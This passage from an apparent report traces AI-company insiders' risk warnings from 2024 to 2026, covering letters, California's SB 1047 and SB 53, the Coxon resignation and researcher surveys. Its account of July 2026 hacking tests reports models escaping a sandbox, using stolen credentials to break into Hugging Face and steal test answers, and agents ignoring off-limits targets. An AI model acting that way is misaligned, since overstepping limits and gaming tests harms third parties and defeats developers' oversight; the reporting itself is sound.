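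Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signers did not accuse any company of hiding a particular dangerous system. The letter is therefore evidence that some insiders thought the channels for warnings were inadequate, but much weaker evidence of what they would have reported.

### Employees back a bill their employers opposed

That summer, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to test for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and to take precautions against them. It would also have protected whistleblowers. On 9 September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement of support, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).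 They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" and that companies could feasibly test for them. The signers included Leike and Hinton, but not all were AI researchers; one was the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI.

The meaning of a signature depended partly on the company's position on the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after amendments. A current OpenAI employee who signed was publicly contradicting the company, while an Anthropic employee was close to the company's own position. Former employees had less to lose. The 120 signers include all of these groups, so fewer than 120 were defying a current employer. Still, signing showed more than signing the 2023 extinction statement did, because these signers backed a particular law with costs for the companies.

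Saunders and Kokotajlo had written their August letter in support of the same bill. They accused OpenAI of violating its own safety procedures when it released GPT-4 in India, and of firing a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They conceded that these incidents had not caused catastrophic harm, but said this was only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet. They also pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. Those positions can be consistent, since a company can believe that AI is dangerous and still think a state law is a bad remedy. OpenAI objected that the bill would slow innovation, but Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that most of the bill's requirements matched promises OpenAI had already made voluntarily, which makes its objection less convincing.

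Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. His complaint appeared in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Newsom did not dismiss the danger, and on the same day he announced a law expanding official work on AI threats to infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024).

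### What SB 53 protects

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower California bill, SB 53. Under it, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger, or punish them for doing so. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need "reasonable cause" to believe, though not proof, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the new law.

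The legislature defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack that kills hundreds if a criminal directs the model through it.

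LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the larger gap is in who is protected. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk. For example, a member of the safety team who learns that a model can help make a deadly virus can safely tell the attorney general. An engineer who works on the product's appearance probably can't, unless the company has also broken a law. A contractor hired to test the model probably has no protection at all, although frontier companies often use contractors for such tests.

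The law is stronger for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, but an employee can also sue.

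SB 53 meets much of the second request in the 2024 letter and little of the third or fourth. It protects employees who report concerns to officials or managers, but not those who go to reporters or publish a post. Companies can still ask departing staff not to criticise them in public, as long as the contract doesn't stop protected reports. Regulators may therefore learn more about what employees fear without the public record changing. LawAI notes that any employee may now also report a large developer to the authorities for making misleading statements about its catastrophic risks.

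### How company leaders' wording changed

While employees were asking for freedom to speak, their chief executives were already speaking about risk often. The Future of Life Institute has collected statements by company leaders as part of an assessment of their firms. The institute campaigns on AI risk and chose the quotations, so they are better for comparing what one person said at different times than for judging that person's whole outlook. The table adds the earliest remarks by Altman and Amodei from ControlAI's collection.

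| Leader | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (2015); worst case is "lights out for all of us" (January 2023) | Living through the singularity "will feel impressive but manageable" (2025) | Milder |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity (2017); AI could enable bioweapons in two to three years (July 2023) | Misuse and AI autonomy could threaten "the lives of millions of people" (2025) | About as strong, more specific and urgent |
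| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change (October 2023) | Like nuclear energy, AI "could also be terribly destructive" (2025) | About the same |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Humanity's "biggest existential threat" (2014); "above zero" chance that AI kills everyone (September 2023) | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" (October 2024); in the long term AI will be in charge, not humans (2025) | No milder about the danger, more resigned to it |

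Altman's change is the clearest, though the quotations alone exaggerate it. He used "lights out" for the worst case and "manageable" for what he expected, so he could have believed both at once. His advice to Congress is a fairer comparison. In May 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's language softened less. In November 2025 the company called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and suggested that research might inform a decision to slow the whole field. It wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them, as Rediff (2025) also reported.

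In 2025 Amodei said that companies could have AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and that half of entry-level office jobs might disappear within five years. He called that year's international AI summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" because governments had shown too little urgency. At the same summit Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the biggest risk could be missing out. Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google, was meanwhile telling interviewers that deceptive AI would be "incredibly dangerous". The statements of a company's most worried executive are therefore a poor guide to the company's overall message.

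Musk's numbers are hard to compare, since "above zero" is consistent with 10–20%, and AI could go bad without killing everyone. His view of what people could do seemed to change more. In 2014 he wanted regulators to step in. By 2025 he was running an AI company and found it difficult to imagine humans staying in charge if machines became vastly more intelligent. Commercial interests may have influenced him and Altman, but a change in wording alone is not enough to show that.

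In October 2024 LeCun, then at Meta, called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." and said it was too early to worry when nobody had any idea how to build something smarter than a house cat. He had said much the same to Russell five years earlier.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its third major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists human extinction among several concerns, along with lost jobs and lost freedoms.

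This statement was narrower than the 2023 pause letter because it let companies go on building ordinary AI tools, but much stricter because its ban on superintelligence had no end date. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this one, as did Bengio and Russell. Bengio said that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and that scientists first had to learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signers.

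The list grew to more than 71,000 names, including 5,000 from a separate petition. Most signatories were members of the public, so the total shows little about opinion in the field. The institute's poll found that 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, which is a different question. In a more relevant result, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

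Critics objected to the conditions. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued that stopping every developer in the world would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power. He also said he did not see how safety research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Kokotajlo, who signed, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy but thought it was common sense. Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". The comparison is a fair defence of stating a goal first, but it doesn't answer Ball's point about enforcement. A country can ban child labour by itself, while a ban on superintelligence fails if one capable developer anywhere ignores it. Consensus would also be hard to reach, since Hinton and LeCun had disagreed for years about much weaker claims.

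Few people at the companies signed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in the corporate leadership, and nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the exception among company heads. Fifteen is a tiny number for three large companies, but signing meant opposing what their employers were openly trying to build. Some employees who shared the worry may have feared for their jobs, and others may have agreed with Ball.

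Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign, as Futurism pointed out, and neither did Hassabis. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 extinction statement but neither of the two appeals that would have restricted their work. In July 2026 Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about slowing down, alongside senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever signed it too, according to Notebookcheck. The signatories asked the American government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

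## 2026: company employees warn under their own names

By November 2025, only fifteen current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a much milder text. In September 2026, several well-placed researchers wrote on social media that AI might kill everyone.

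### The incidents before the July statement

The signatories' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. By mid-2026 this looked less remote. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In April the company had revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that nobody had noticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

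Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. They were running in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no way out, but they found an unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. With stolen credentials and further exploits, they entered the live systems of Hugging Face and stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

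The statement appeared a week later, so the break-in probably prompted some of the signatures. David Krueger, who had helped to organise the 2023 extinction statement, guessed that many signers felt a general unease with many causes. Some signers' published comments fit that guess. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had worked for three years on measuring what AI systems can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been a shock.

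### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signers saw a "real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they neither said what should trigger a slowdown nor mentioned extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers. He told Nolan that they did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later, with support from a third party.

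They use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why no company slows down by itself. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a result worth 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, 1 instead of 0 if it races), so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3.

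The answer changes if the winner might lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Each company then does better to slow down, as long as it can be sure the other has too. That requires a reliable way to check, which is roughly what the signatories wanted the government to help develop.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the companies were overplaying this argument. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he said that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down, and that the companies' idea of pacing amounted to not speeding up a lot. He has a point, because the example offers only two choices, while a company that is ahead could slow down somewhat and keep its lead, though it would have to know how close its rivals were.

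Not all the signers gave their names. The list had 1,171 entries a day after release and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. By September it had roughly 1,400. Earlier appeals had drawn far fewer people from inside the companies.

| Appeal | Employees who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 5 current, 1 of them by name | Freedom to criticise their employers |
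| Statement on SB 1047, September 2024 | About 120, current and former | A particular state law |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 15 current, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | A ban until superintelligence is safe and has public support |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,171 a day after release, roughly 1,400 by September | Government support for tools that could slow AI development |

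The growth in numbers is weaker evidence of courage than the table may suggest. Amodei signed, as did at least four of his Anthropic co-founders (Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An engineer at either company who signed was agreeing with the boss, unlike the few who had backed a ban nine months before. The organisers also defined "frontier company" broadly enough to include two younger firms, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and some signers worked on strategy or policy rather than research. The total also doesn't show what share of employees agreed.

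Meta's presence was more of a break with the past. In 2023 none of the company's leaders signed the extinction statement, and LeCun, its best-known scientist, was the leading critic of the idea of extinction risk from AI. By July 2026 LeCun had left, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, as did Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. Song had already signed the 2023 statement as a Berkeley professor, so at least one of the three was already worried when Meta hired her.

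### What signers wrote in their own words

Of the first 1,171 signers, 76 added comments, which the organisers labelled as personal views. Many were blunter than the text they had signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models that arrived every couple of weeks. Zhao wrote that the companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

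Others raised concerns that had little to do with catastrophe. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered American support for the effort essential to the liberties of the free world. Like the signers of the 2023 pause letter, these people agreed on a remedy but worried about different dangers.

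John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. If a thousand researchers each privately want a way to slow down but each thinks the others don't, none of them will propose it. This mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and a public list of signers corrects it. Schulman did not say that the mistake had been widespread, and nobody surveyed the signers about what they had expected their colleagues to think.

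Four days before the statement, a group of companies led by Microsoft had published a letter with a different message about safety. Its 235 signatories argued against relying solely on closed models, because outsiders cannot examine them and a few providers become single points of failure. They wanted developers to be free to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can run and study the model. Published weights are hard to recall, so a government would find it harder to slow the whole field if the strongest models were open. The signatories include OpenAI, which helped write the statement and signed the letter within a few weeks.

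### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to Monday, but other reports give Tuesday, which was the 8th.)

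He wrote that people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood the risk well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He did not call the safety work at either company fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also asked other employees to rethink their work.

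Coxon made two further claims about what his colleagues believed. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The word "could" makes this claim weaker than it sounds, because someone who puts the chance at 1% also believes that it could happen. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private (The Washington Times, 2026).

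The second claim describes a mild form of preference falsification. An executive who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% and tells a reporter that AI carries "serious risks" has said nothing false, but most readers will imagine a much smaller number. Coxon had worked inside two of the companies and could have heard such talk, but he named nobody and gave no pair of private and public statements for outsiders to compare. Some executives had also been quite blunt in public. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Russell had reported much the same thing about senior researchers ten years earlier, also without names. A second report makes the pattern more believable, though both men share the worry and may notice it more readily in others.

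Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting a company he partly owned.

### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting it to pursue what people intend) and was not clearly on track to have one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects this post and several others, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* gives a wider round-up.

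| Person | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Marks | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and the more senior they are, the more concerned |
| Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic; formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among her peers at both companies |
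| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | Would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Has no estimate for extinction, but humanity will be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace |
| Julie Steele | Safety team, OpenAI | The industry needs to slow down |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

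Marks, Wang and Steele each wrote that they were speaking for themselves. Hubinger presented his figure as his own but used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone. Readers could easily take that belief as Anthropic's position, though the company did not say it was. A spokesperson told CNBC that Anthropic had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

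Hubinger was considerably more worried than the typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey, though Nolan compares his figure to the survey's similar 10% median for human inability to control advanced AI. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance to extinction alone within a decade. The survey question had no ten-year limit and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Hubinger was the first to give such a figure while in charge of the work meant to prevent the outcome, and to add that his employer had no plan. Leike had already resigned from OpenAI when he criticized its priorities, but Hubinger was still at Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall remarks that no public relations team would have approved the post.

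Marks's remark about seniority is harder to interpret. If it is true, the people with the most information are the most worried, which would be a reason to take the worry seriously. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company they presented as more focused on safety, and early employees presumably joined partly because they agreed. They would then be both senior and worried regardless of what they had learned since. Marks gave no figures, and the pattern may not hold at other companies.

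Paul Christiano's statement carried weight because he had led alignment work at OpenAI and was later head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He had also co-written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, and he joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's post (The Next Web says it was the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation). He wrote that recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He hoped people would not build superintelligence without more robust alignment. If they did, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He gave no probability.

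Three weeks later, Neel Nanda, the only current employee who had signed the 2024 letter under his own name, said in a video that he saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, had recorded him and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a website called frominside.ai. Several said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", and that nobody knew whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead".

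These public statements may not reflect the opinion of the companies' staff as a whole. Most of those who replied work on safety, and in 2021 safety specialists already gave higher estimates than the field did. An employee who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain from arguing with a departing colleague in front of millions of people. The July statement does not show what staff think about extinction, because its signers said nothing about it. The best available guess may be from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who publishes the newsletter Interconnects and who thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He wrote that a substantial group at the frontier companies sincerely held views like Coxon's, and that he was not sure it was a majority.

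### Those who rejected the warning

Lambert's main objection was to the forecast of runaway self-improvement. As he set out the argument, progress is fast and depends heavily on AI tools, which already exceed people in some areas, so AI will work on itself until it exceeds people in all of them. He thought the last step did not follow, because people still have to decide what to build and how to divide computing power, which slows everything down. He also thought that models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming remain weak at intuition and creativity, so they will speed up some parts of research and leave others as slow as before. He called this "lossy self-improvement", and pointed out that nobody had yet seen efficiency gains build on one another in the way a runaway process would require.

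He also conceded that researchers at the frontier companies had repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he had. That counts against him, though he is right that a good record does not guarantee the next forecast. One reader objected that the Hugging Face break-in already showed a loss of control, without any self-improvement. The reader quoted a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood, a safety research group, which found that the agents knew the company was off limits but very rarely held back because of it. Lambert found this behaviour fairly encouraging because the models were pursuing the task people had given them, although Bostrom's worry was that AI would pursue a task in just this way.

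Lambert also wrote that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic found that people inside worked with "a religious energy" and that the atmosphere distorted their judgment. If he is right, social pressure at these companies may push people towards expressing fear, and their private remarks could reflect that pressure as much as cautious quotes to newspapers reflect the opposite pressure. Like Coxon, Lambert offered impressions rather than measurements.

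Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, was much angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the danger came from one narrow type of system, the agent, which is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Most agents are harmless, he wrote, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work that found no severe incidents. The ones that broke into companies over the summer had hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on their actions and days to run without supervision. Newport did not believe that such agents could become superintelligent by themselves, but he thought they could still do great harm and wanted AI companies to stop developing them at once.

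Newport therefore demanded more than the July signatories had, although he was far less worried about extinction. Gary Marcus's position was similar. He had signed the 2023 pause letter and had called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. His doubt applies most directly to Hubinger's claim about every human being, and less to Christiano's about losing control and the deaths of most people. The short September posts did not describe a scenario in detail, so they left his doubt largely unanswered.

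Security specialists were calmer. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice might be an easier place to start than alignment. LeCun agreed in stronger terms. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed leaky sandboxes for the break-ins. On 1 October he told Forlini that he had no concerns about extinction and that Amodei was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

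Anthropic moved away from this explanation. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests because someone had mistakenly left the test setups connected to the internet, and it called these mainly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Both causes were necessary, since either a sealed sandbox or a model that respected the limits of its task would have prevented the break-ins. People who expect sandboxes to hold as models improve will side with LeCun. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne gave a reason to doubt that they will hold. Existing defences were built against human attackers, who have to sleep, while 10,000 coordinating agents can keep probing until they find a way in.

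Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning two days after it appeared. At a defence conference he said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the end of humanity, and that all of these fears had "coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He thought the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the potential harms. Coxon and the July signatories would agree about cooperation but regard competition as the source of the problem, and Michael did not address that argument in his reported remarks. He was in charge of speeding up the military's use of AI, and had helped lead negotiations with Anthropic that ended with the Pentagon calling the company a threat to its supply chain. He was therefore not a neutral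 judge of an Anthropic researcher's claims, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Critics most often dismissed the warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour, a writer and not an AI researcher, argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who call their product a threat to humanity are claiming supreme importance for their work and seeking huge investment, while the harm AI already does goes unnoticed. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that LeCun had said in May that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He also said that some teenagers were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). LeCun had by then founded his own AI company, so he too had an interest in what people believed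 about his competitors.

The charge that the warnings are marketing fits some of the evidence, but not the September posts very well. A company that says its product might overpower humanity also implies that the product is very capable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was short of investors. But a company would hardly advertise that it has no plan for controlling what it sells, and Coxon was urging the company's staff to reconsider their jobs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people took Hubinger's post either as calculated fear marketing or as a terrible blunder. Lambert, who had good reason to welcome the marketing theory, thought that Coxon was sincere.

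### Why this warning travelled further

Coxon's thread had more than 150 million views by 11 September. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million in 2024, so Coxon's thread had roughly 25 times as many. Huamani (2026) writes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that figure is probably too high, because one person can account for several views.

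Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained that OpenAI put products before safety, while Coxon wrote that everyone might die within a few years. The resignations of February 2026 resembled Coxon's even less. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic with a two-page, footnoted letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Sharma's letter had about a million views in its first two days. Coxon may have reached more people partly because the message was simpler and more frightening.

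The public had also changed. As Fortune (2026) points out, the Hugging Face break-in gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would have been a crime if a person had done it. Many Americans had turned against data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about the price of electricity. According to Lambert, Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.

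Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering cause, an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Timur Kuran developed the concept with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This happens as easily with false claims as with true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, or that more researchers agreed with him than had agreed with Hinton in 2023.

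Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated the claims. Later that month Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in September, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one.

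### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. The Associated Press reported both sides in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers rejected that account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

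The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since an employee assigned to work with an outside evaluator can still tell it something that company rules forbid. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared, what the rules said and whether OpenAI enforced them equally against people who did not work on safety. Outsiders would need the investigation's findings to judge any of this.

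In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. The messages could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees act on what they think the company punishes. A month earlier, OpenAI staff such as Steele and Wolfe had posted their worries under their own names. If fewer do so after October, outsiders will not be able to tell whether employees are less worried or just more cautious about speaking publicly.

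California's SB 53 may not help in a case like this one, because it covers reports to officials or inside the company, and METR is an outside evaluator. METR may still understand the technical details better than the officials do.

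## Surveys since 2023 and the dispute over their wording

Employees who might lose their jobs over a public post risk much less by answering an anonymous survey. Since 2023 several teams have anonymously surveyed thousands of researchers about AI's risks, and the results of the two largest surveys seem to conflict. In January 2024, according to Scientific American, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In March 2026 a team at University College London (UCL) reported that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures are accurate, but the first is an estimated probability and the second is a share of respondents. Each team has criticised the other's methods.

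### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again between 5 and 24 October 2023. It invited roughly 20,000 authors and offered each $50 for taking part. Nearly all of the 2,778 respondents answered two questions about disaster.

One question was the long-run question from earlier rounds, with its five outcomes. The other had three versions, which differed only in the cause and the time limit, and AI Impacts chose at random which one each person saw. Every version began "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

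| Question | Answers | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

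At one point Grace and colleagues say that their figures for the three extinction questions are the shares of people who answered more than 10%. That can't be right for the question about control, because the reported share is over half and the median answer was 10%, so at most half of the answers can have been higher. The wording in their abstract, "at least 10%", fits the numbers.

The mean probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave much higher figures. Respondents' seniority made little difference.

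In 2023, the year Hinton and Bengio changed their public positions, surveyed researchers expected powerful AI sooner than they had in 2022 but gave lower estimates of the danger. In 2022 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a year later they gave even odds for 2047. The share who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts had added four venues in between, but respondents from the original two conferences, who made up 58% of the sample, answered much like the rest, so the new venues probably don't explain the drop. The average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, which suggests that people moved towards the middle.

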